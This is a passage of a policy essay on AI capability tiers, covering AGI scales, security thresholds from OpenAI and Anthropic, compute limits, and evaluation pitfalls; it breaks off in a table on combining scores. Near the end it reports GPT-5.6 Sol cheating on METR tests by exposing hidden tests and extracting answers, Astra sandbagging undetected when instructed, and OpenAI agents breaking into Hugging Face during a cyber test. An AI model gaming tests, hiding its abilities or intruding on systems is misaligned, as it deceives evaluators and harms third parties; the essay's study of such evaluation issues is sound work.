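In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of AI capability. Level 1 is a chatbot. Level 2, a "reasoner", solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Level 3 is an agent that can act for a user over several days, Level 4 is an innovator that can help invent things, and Level 5 is an AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI told its staff that it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

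A minister can picture these roles more easily than a percentile, and the several days of independent work at Level 3 are close to something a tester can measure. But the ladder combines ability, which "reasoner" describes, with how much a person delegates, which is mostly what "agent" describes. Google DeepMind's ladder keeps the two separate. A developer could move a reasoner up a level without training a new model, by giving it a harness with tools and permission to use them.

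The order of the levels is also doubtful. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, helps researchers with discovery but can't hold a conversation. OpenAI presumably had general systems in mind, but even a general model might contribute to an invention in an hour and then lose track of a routine job that takes a week. The top level also doesn't specify the size of the organisation, which could be a bakery or a ministry.

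### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a percentage score instead of assigning them to tiers. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which corresponds to a score of 100 percent. The scoring categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing how people's scores on different tests vary together.

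The test has ten domains worth ten points each. Each domain's points are divided among smaller abilities, and the total score is the sum. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. It earned both points for deduction, two of the four for induction, both for working out what other people believe, the single point for planning, and none for adapting to unstated rules.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
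|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date because developers have released much stronger models, but they show how the method works. The total more than doubled in two years while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. A planner who saw only the totals would have missed this weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues considered perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

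*From Checklists to Clusters* objects to the equal weights. With equal weights, a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage earns nine points from the two domains, and so does a system with the scores reversed. It seems odd to treat these as equal failures, since the first system forgets everything between sessions while the second is only slow. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accepted that other weights could be reasonable and warned that a system with an overall score of 90 percent and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Their remedy is to publish the ten domain scores beside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead proposes a formula that lowers the scores of uneven systems.

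Publishing all ten scores lets a government see where a system is weak, but a tier based on the overall score still doesn't reflect those weaknesses. If a rule takes effect at 80 percent, the system that cannot retain memories still triggers it.

### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Its framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

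In the proposed assessment, testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developer has never seen and an independent body has checked. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty and draw a profile with ten values.

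Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that result. The framework does not number the profiles as levels or attach consequences to them, although they resemble the start of a tier system.

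Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good existing tests are public, so developers may have trained models on them. In the announcement *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. They offered $200,000 in prizes and planned to name the winners on 1 June 2026. Until someone has built the tests and collected the human scores, a government could adopt the plan but could not use it to place a model relative to people.

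Morris, Dafoe and Legg worked on both the 2023 levels and the new framework. Two months before the framework, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by Morris, Dafoe and others, proposed profiles to record how uneven the skills of frontier models are. Google DeepMind has not withdrawn its levels, but its recent work on measurement emphasizes a system's profile much more than its rank.

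### Which people

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to all such comparisons. It argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human level" has no clear meaning, and that no person is strictly general, because people are good at the tasks their lives have prepared them for. This is a strong argument against using "human" in a statute without defining it. It is weaker against a tier, because the drafters can name the sample of people they mean. Choosing that sample is a policy decision, and the published ladders use different samples.

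Morris and colleagues compare AI with adults who already have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate people. But the grid does not specify which group counts as skilled, and a model might write better than 95 percent of literate adults and worse than most professional speechwriters. The grid's inventors were not quite consistent themselves, as they rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. A comparison with working illustrators might have led to a different rating.

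Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample is much easier to reproduce in another country or another year, but it sets a low bar in specialist fields. A model could beat nearly the whole sample at chemistry while knowing less than a second-year chemistry student, so an official worried about chemical weapons would need to compare it with chemists instead.

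Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" would be an unusual person. They explain that a full score represents mastery of every dimension they test, not just a college degree. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the work of Iran's Guardian Council, calculus and mentally folding shapes. Many graduates would fail some of these, but the published scores cover only AI systems, so the number is unknown.

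A similar problem arises whenever a tier requires a given standard in everything. By definition, half of a sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but still well below half. Competent AGI is even more demanding, since nobody matches the median professional in most fields of mental work, such as law, programming, accounting and translation. A tier that sounds like an average worker may therefore require a broader range of skills than any worker has, and a planner who waits for it will probably see large effects in particular professions first.

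### Which tasks

The two Google DeepMind papers emphasize different kinds of test. Morris and colleagues prefer realistic, open-ended tasks and doubt whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in a machine. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that each isolate one faculty, to find out why a system fails. Isolated tasks are easier to score and repeat, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show that a weakness in attention, for example, predicts failure at a real job. They add that a general profile can't replace a trial of the actual work a system will do, which is a reason for contracting officers to treat any of these tier systems as background.

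Because nobody can list every task that a general system might perform, Morris and colleagues conclude that the benchmark should be a living one, to which testers keep adding tasks. They also point out that it is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, since the assessor only has to find things that people typically can do and the system can't. Today's models are so uneven that a determined sceptic may be able to find such failures for a long time, which is another reason to fix the required share of tasks in advance.

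Hendrycks and colleagues specify each task in words, give a few examples and let the assessor use the best tests available, rather than fixing a set of questions. This approach protects the score from developers who train on the questions, and it should age well. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different assessors can publish different scores for the same model, but an official who had to defend a decision in court would find that hard to accept.

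According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the underlying theory gives this approach some stability, because psychologists developed it for other purposes and people who propose an AGI test can't rewrite it. But the people proposing the test still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the domains and add up the results. A government that borrowed the method would have to publish its own choices on each point.

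Researchers also disagree about whether a model's tools should count towards its abilities. Some models make up for poor memory by working with very long documents, or for unreliable recall by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make models seem more general than they are. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because this is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They acknowledge that this approach can treat adding a tool as an increase in intelligence, much like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

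Whether a tier should distinguish remembering from looking things up should probably depend on the decision it informs. A benefits office that wants correct answers has little reason to care whether a model remembered the rules or looked them up. A planner who wants to know whether AI could soon run a project for months has more reason to ask about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds for missing memory fail once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

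### How much a rung reveals about security

Morris and colleagues connect their levels to risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from people who misuse a system or make mistakes with it. At Expert level, they also expect widespread job losses, and at the two highest levels they add the risk that a system deceives its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal. They worry that rapid movement between levels could outpace diplomacy, and they say that each level still needs a fuller analysis of its risks.

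The larger difficulty is that an overall level hides the skills that matter most to a security official. A general model at Level 2 might be at Level 4 in hacking or chemistry, and Morris and colleagues note that the order in which a system acquires such skills could be dangerous. They recommend that developers publish each model's levels across different skills, which would let an official check its hacking level directly.

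The percentage score has the same weakness, but more severely. A text-only model could lose as many as 28 points because it can't see or hear: ten for visual processing, ten for auditory processing and eight of the ten for working memory. These gaps would not stop it from writing malicious software. Another model that could see and hear might score far higher but be much less useful to a hacker.

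The framework of ten faculties has no separate category for weapons or cyber skills. It also leaves out what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Two models with identical profiles might differ in how readily they take risks. Burnell and colleagues regard propensities as critical for deployment decisions but outside the scope of their paper.

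Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous skills in a general benchmark and testing them in a secure environment, but they note that a public test could help malicious developers improve those skills. Hendrycks and colleagues define two kinds of dangerous system without reference to the AGI score. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They write that some systems of strategic importance could arrive before AGI does.

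## Thresholds based on security effects

A government can also grade AI systems by what they make possible rather than by how closely they match a person. One example is Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of "Cyberwarfare AI."

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) recommends this approach to American officials. It reports on a meeting that the Federation, a policy research group, held in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funded the work. About 80 people attended from government, national security bodies, universities, companies and civil society, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The meeting's rules barred attributing remarks to named speakers, so readers can't tell who held which view or how many people shared it.

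### The Federation's signposts

Participants thought academic benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. One example was the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A model that does well on it may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, which is the sort of ability security officials worry about. Participants also expected such abilities to arrive unevenly, so a single test would probably miss some of them.

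Speakers described AGI by its effects. One imagined millions of AI programmers, limited in number only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies in a permanent fog of war. A third described a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research. A model could fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

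After the meeting the Federation proposed that agencies define advanced AI by capability and watch for signs that a system can:

- automate a significant part of research and development;
- work on its own for long periods;
- contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions.

The Federation put these forward as options for discussion and does not claim that any participant endorsed them.

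As written, the signposts would fail the test that two assessors should reach the same answer, because "significant", "long" and "meaningfully" have no agreed values. Sarma and colleagues' triggers for revising strategy come close to supplying two of these values, with thresholds of more than half of AI research and software projects of several weeks. Military decisions have no similar figure, and one would be hard to set. A general who reads a chatbot's summary of an intelligence report has arguably let AI contribute to a decision. A reckless commander could also give real authority to a weak model, so this signpost partly measures how much people trust a system.

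Participants' criticism of benchmarks applies best to fixed examinations on subjects that have little to do with security. Evaluators still have to test whether a system can work alone for a long time, and the time horizon, which a background paper for the meeting describes as one way to track AI progress, is itself a benchmark.

Sarma and colleagues consider the research signpost, the automation of AI research, the best leading indicator of sudden gains in capability, but the companies doing the research are best placed to measure it. A company may not want to publish its measurements, since they could help competitors or attract regulators. Outsiders would then have to rely on indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues expect to be far less reliable.

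### From a threat to a safeguard

AI developers already use thresholds based on security effects to decide how to protect their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber operations, and AI that improves AI. It has no threshold for military planning, so a defence department that wanted to use the Federation's third signpost would have to write its own tests.

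OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September 2026, shows how the method works in biology. OpenAI starts by specifying a type of person and the harm they might cause. The High level concerns a novice who wants to make a known pathogen, and the Critical level concerns an expert who wants to make a new one. Specialists then identify the bottlenecks, the steps at which such a person would usually fail, and OpenAI looks for tests that represent them.

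Lack of practical laboratory skill is one obstacle for a novice. To test this skill, scientists with doctorates wrote 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote 156 questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 48.4 percent. The threshold still compares AI with people, but with biologists rather than a representative sample of adults.

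For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of real experiments. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein alter its function. Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60. It also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI set most of these thresholds after surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

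The human protein is harmless, so the test is only indirect evidence about pathogens. A low score is fairly reassuring, but a high one would not show whether the model could design something dangerous. This link between a test and a harm is the weakest part of the method. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on security as unfinished work in the field. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including Irregular, which tests models for AI developers.

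Safeguards also depend on the threat. OpenAI expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it relies on refusals, automatic blocks and bans to make that help hard to get, and worries less about a single answer that slips through. An expert might need only one good idea, so safeguards that work well at the High level could be inadequate at the Critical level. A government that copied the levels would also need to match its safeguards to the threat at each level.

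### Astra's Critical designation

In cybersecurity, OpenAI puts a model at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger hacking operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It first treated a model this way in February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, either of which is enough:

- The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
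- The model can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when a person gives it only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, after more tests, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

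Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but this was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from the following year, and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

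OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

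The results from Irregular were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results could be right, since the testers chose different targets and gave the model different resources. The classification depends heavily on how assessors interpret "many" and "hardened", and an assessor who relied on Irregular's tests could reasonably have left Astra at High.

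OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher level, because underestimating a model that can break into banks or power grids is worse than restricting one that can't. The company had begun to tighten its controls while the designation was still uncertain. A government could take the same precaution by placing a system in a tier once assessors can no longer rule out the relevant capability. This would give planners earlier warning but cause some false alarms.

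At the Critical level, OpenAI has to protect a model during development as well as before release. It encrypted saved versions of Astra, restricted access to them, and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it. It also required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before employees could use it widely. It took these precautions partly because, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's threat model therefore includes attacks that a model carries out without instructions from a malicious user.

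The public can use Astra, but OpenAI initially limited access to the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to include more defenders later. Astra went on sale two days after the designation, though OpenAI had already worked on the safeguards for several weeks. OpenAI chose the level, judged whether its own safeguards were good enough, and stood to earn money from the release. A government that relied on company designations would be relying on judgments subject to this conflict of interest.

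### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's summary of the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. The two thresholds resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology, although the boundaries may differ.

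Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had classified as CB-1 as a precaution. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2. Experts who used the model found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the right expertise didn't notice. These weaknesses meant that it could not replace a scarce specialist.

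This explains well why the model failed, but another assessor would find the assessment hard to repeat. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's similar decision about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, pointed out how much that decision depended on labor-intensive evaluations. Experts can notice problems that an automatic test would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and a different panel might be easier to impress.

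Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks company policies, the threshold previously focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet it now, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Yet in June 2026 it placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 while stating that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Under the old wording, the model might well have crossed the threshold. If a government had tied a rule to CB-2, Anthropic's rewording would have changed the rule without any decision by that government.

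Anthropic's safeguards are finer-grained than the two thresholds. Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 are both at CB-1, but Anthropic restricts biology research more tightly on Opus 5.5 because it is more capable. In practice, this creates an unnamed grade between CB-1 and CB-2. That seems sensible, since a model just below a dangerous threshold needs more care than one far below it. A government scale could give the intermediate grade a number.

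Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which makes the Federation's first signpost more precise. It asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and whether a model could substitute for its research staff. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on a test built from engineering problems that the staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace them would score 85 percent. OpenAI's Astra fixed 78 percent of 41 real faults from the company's own research experiments, which is below OpenAI's mark for the High level. The two companies used different problems, so an official can't conclude from these scores that Astra is the better researcher.

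An official also cannot compare the models' levels in cybersecurity. Anthropic tests its models for hacking skill, but its summary reports thresholds only for weapons and AI research. Opus 5.5 therefore has no cybersecurity level to compare with Astra's "Critical". A government scheme would have to use the same list of threats and, as far as possible, the same tests for all developers.

### Training compute as a threshold

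Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the same figure. Legislators use training compute as a substitute for measuring security effects because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

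The threshold is easy to administer because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards from company records. Unlike a capability test, it has no questions that could leak, and nobody has to decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's best performance.

For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

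Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text used to train it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the limit. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed it.

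An outside analyst can estimate the same quantity from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the training run. For example, a laboratory with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The analyst may not know whether the laboratory used all its chips for one model, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

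Compute thresholds become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and the amount needed halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years, so it would fall far below the limit but be just as dangerous. A legislature could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to supervise many more developers.

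Anthropic's range of models suggests that this problem is real. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small model for summaries and other high-volume work, yet Anthropic treats it as CB-1, the same level as Opus 5.5. Small models usually take less compute to train, so a compute limit that covered Opus 5.5 might not cover Haiku 5.5. The formula also leaves out much of what developers now do to improve their models. It doesn't count the operations a model uses to reason before answering, or those used to train a larger model whose answers are used to train a smaller one.

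Compute is more useful for forecasting than for assigning tiers. Sarma and colleagues list it among the inputs with predictive value because it follows from the economics of hardware. A government could use it to choose which models to test first, then assign tiers based on the results.

### What comparisons with people leave out

Even a good measure of skill doesn't show how often an AI system succeeds, what it costs, how many copies can run or what those copies can access. Capability tiers that compare AI with people mostly leave out these properties, which can matter more to an official than a few more percentiles of ability.

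An attacker may need a model to succeed only once, while a benefits office needs it to get every case right. OpenAI reports that Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long hacking exercises at least once, but that its average success rate was 59 percent. Even a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. In benefits work, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a ten-step case without error only 60 percent of the time. A tier for dangerous skills should therefore be based on the best result from many attempts, and a tier for procurement on how often the system fails.

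Cost limits who can use a capability. Irregular estimated that each successful attack cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. A drop this large could bring attacks that only a rich state could afford within reach of a criminal group, even if the model stayed in the same tier on a scale based on human percentiles. Cost should be measured per successful task, since a cheap model that usually fails may be expensive to use.

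A skilled model can do more work when many copies of it run at once. When Astra attacked the browser and the operating system, OpenAI let it use up to 64 subagents, additional instances of the model that can work on parts of a problem at the same time, which a human expert cannot do. If one chip could run ten copies of a model, a data centre with 100,000 chips could run a million, and halving the computation each copy needs would double that number. The speaker at the Capitol had this ability in mind when describing programmers limited only by computing power. An official could use the number of chips and the computation each copy needs to estimate how many copies could run.

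Giving a model tools can immediately change what it can do. OpenAI qualifies Astra's designation with "with the right tools and access", and in the browser trial Astra had source code, debugging software and the internet. The same model in a chat window with no tools could explain an attack but couldn't carry it out. Anthropic sells one model under two names for a similar reason. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on cyber and biological work, is available only through Anthropic's security product and programmes for trusted users. A tier for the underlying model helps a planner who worries about the model being stolen, but a contracting officer needs to know what the version on sale can do with the agency's tools.

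### General competence and unforeseen uses

A list of separate thresholds can cover only the threats that somebody has thought of. Participants at the Federation's meeting attributed the danger in biology more to faster research in general than to any specialised tool, and they thought that other abilities depend on reasoning. Astra partly fits this account, since OpenAI reported gains in both hacking and ordinary programming. A model that reasons better and works longer on its own will probably also improve at fraud, propaganda and tasks that no one has written a test for. It might stay just below every threshold and still endanger a government that had prepared only for the listed threats.

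Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI, however it is defined. The September models support this warning. Astra reached OpenAI's highest level in cybersecurity but fell short of Critical capability in biology and High capability in fixing research faults. Anthropic already restricts Opus 5.5 because it might help people make weapons, although the company judges that the model is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. A government that waited for a system to match people at most tasks would have tightened security later than the companies did.

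This seems to settle the question of timing, so rules that restrict dangerous models should depend on specific thresholds. To address the remaining worry about unforeseen uses, a government could add one or two broad measures, such as how long a system can work independently and what share of AI research it can automate. A large rise in either would require officials to look for new threats and add thresholds if necessary, but it need not trigger any restriction by itself.

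Anthropic has partly moved away from thresholds for a related reason. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on its evaluations, the policy it adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold and more to an overall assessment of risk. Its strongest models had reached the top of many concrete tests, so assessments relied more on judgement. An overall assessment can account for combinations that a list would miss, but it is harder for a second assessor to repeat or for a supplier to challenge.

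Neither approach works if a model can hide what it can do. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. The finding is not evidence that Astra did this on its own. Still, Harrigan was sensible to include strategic deception in his list, because a model's skill at deception affects how far officials can trust its other scores.

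Any ladder would therefore have to combine several dimensions, and the three kinds of official would give them different weights.

| Dimension | Intelligence officer | Contracting officer | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills, such as hacking or weapons work | High priority, but hard to test on an unreleased foreign model | Needed for security conditions, with little bearing on ordinary work | Main trigger for stronger safeguards |
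| Automation of AI research | High priority, but visible mainly inside companies | Rarely relevant | Early warning of sudden gains |
| Length of independent work | Testable if the model is on sale | Guide to how much supervision staff must provide | Prompt to look for new threats |
| Contribution to military decisions | Sought in doctrine, exercises and purchases | Relevant to defence contracts | Reason to open talks with a rival |
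| Strategic deception | Reason to doubt reported test scores | Relevant where staff can't check the work | Reason to require outside monitoring |
| Reliability | Hard to judge from outside | Central to most purchases | Guide to how soon organisations will depend on a system |
| Cost per successful task | Indicates which groups could afford an attack | Central to value for money | Indicates how widely a threat could spread |
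| Number of copies | Can be estimated from chips and data centres | Determines whether a supplier can meet demand | Indicates the scale of a possible shock |
| Access to tools | Shows what a foreign agency allows its systems to do | Must match the agency's own software and permissions | Something the government can restrict |
| Training compute | Often the best available estimate | Almost no use | Helps decide which models to test first |

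## Setting cut-offs and placing a system in a tier

After choosing its dimensions, a ministry still has to turn test results into a tier. Officials must choose tests, set the testing conditions, run the tests, combine the scores, state how uncertain the result is, assign a tier and decide when to review it. Careful assessors can make different choices at any of these steps and place the same model several tiers apart.

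Existing guidance helps more with running tests than with setting cut-offs. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes the interpretation of results, so a government that followed it would still have to write its own rules for cut-offs.

### Choosing the tests

The guide recommends that testers define what they want to measure before they look for a benchmark. "Length of independent work" could refer to software projects only or to any office job, and the ministry would have to say whether a person may answer the model's questions during the work. If the ministry then used a benchmark of coding tasks, its tier would describe independent work in software, and a contracting officer couldn't infer from it that the model can run a two-week tendering exercise.

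Testers who want to automate grading tend to pick tasks whose answers a computer can check, and these may not be the tasks the ministry cares about. The guide suggests deciding deliberately whether to automate, and comparing the computer's marks with human judgements on a sample of answers.

The test also needs questions hard enough to separate models near the cut-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. It says Astra has reached the limit of what these tests can measure. Such a test, which testers call saturated, can still show that a weaker model has reached a low tier, but it can't separate two models that both score 99 percent, even if one is far more capable. The top tier therefore needs a test that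 the best current models mostly fail.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on simple turn-based games that it has never seen, without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If a government set the cut-off at 80 percent, for example, Astra would miss the tier in the Standard harness and reach it in the Provider Adapter. This would be true at all six reasoning settings ARC Prize tried, since Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent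 in the Standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

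OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable, because customers use the model with these features switched on. ARC Prize's minimal harness is also reasonable, because ARC Prize wants to compare developers on equal terms and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. It now publishes and labels both results.

A government could choose the test harness to suit the decision. A contracting officer should ask for results from the harness the agency will use. A planner worried about a stolen model needs results from the best harness a thief could plausibly build, while an analyst comparing two developers may prefer one common interface.

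Officials should at least avoid comparing results across harnesses. After Astra's release, news reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra's score was about eight times Sol's in that harness, but the mismatched figures made it look nearly thirteen times as high.

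### When a model cheats

Even with a fixed harness, testers have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

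METR normally marks such attempts as failures. It also calculated Sol's time horizon (the task length at which Sol succeeds half the time) in two other ways. The table compares the results with an illustrative cut-off of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Position relative to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
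| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

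METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but based that judgement partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A government that used the same evidence to place Sol in a tier would have to admit that it had relied on judgement.

The 40-hour cut-off is also too high for the test to measure directly. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and an entire day. A time horizon of 40 hours is therefore an extrapolation, and a ministry that wanted this threshold would first need to pay for longer tasks.

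For a ministry worried about cyber attacks, the cheating is evidence, because a model that breaks into the system testing it has shown some of the skills needed for an attack, even if it has not shown that it can finish a software project. The ministry could record the cheating under cyber operations and score the failed project separately.

The ministry should write down its preferred rule before the model arrives. Otherwise, an official who already wants Sol in a particular tier can choose the rule that puts it there. The international guide recommends this kind of preregistration, in which testers agree on their methods and draft the report before they begin.

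### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a ministry scores models from 0 to 100 on five dimensions. Scores below 40 are in Tier 1, Tier 2 begins at 40, Tier 3 at 60 and Tier 4 at 80. The ministry gives one model 92 for cyber operations, 84 for AI research, 81 for biological weapons work, 62 for independent work and 31 for strategic deception.

| Rule | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum: every dimension must reach the cut-off | The lowest score is 31 | 1 |
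| Average: the mean score must reach the cut-off | 350 ÷ 5 = 70 | 3 |
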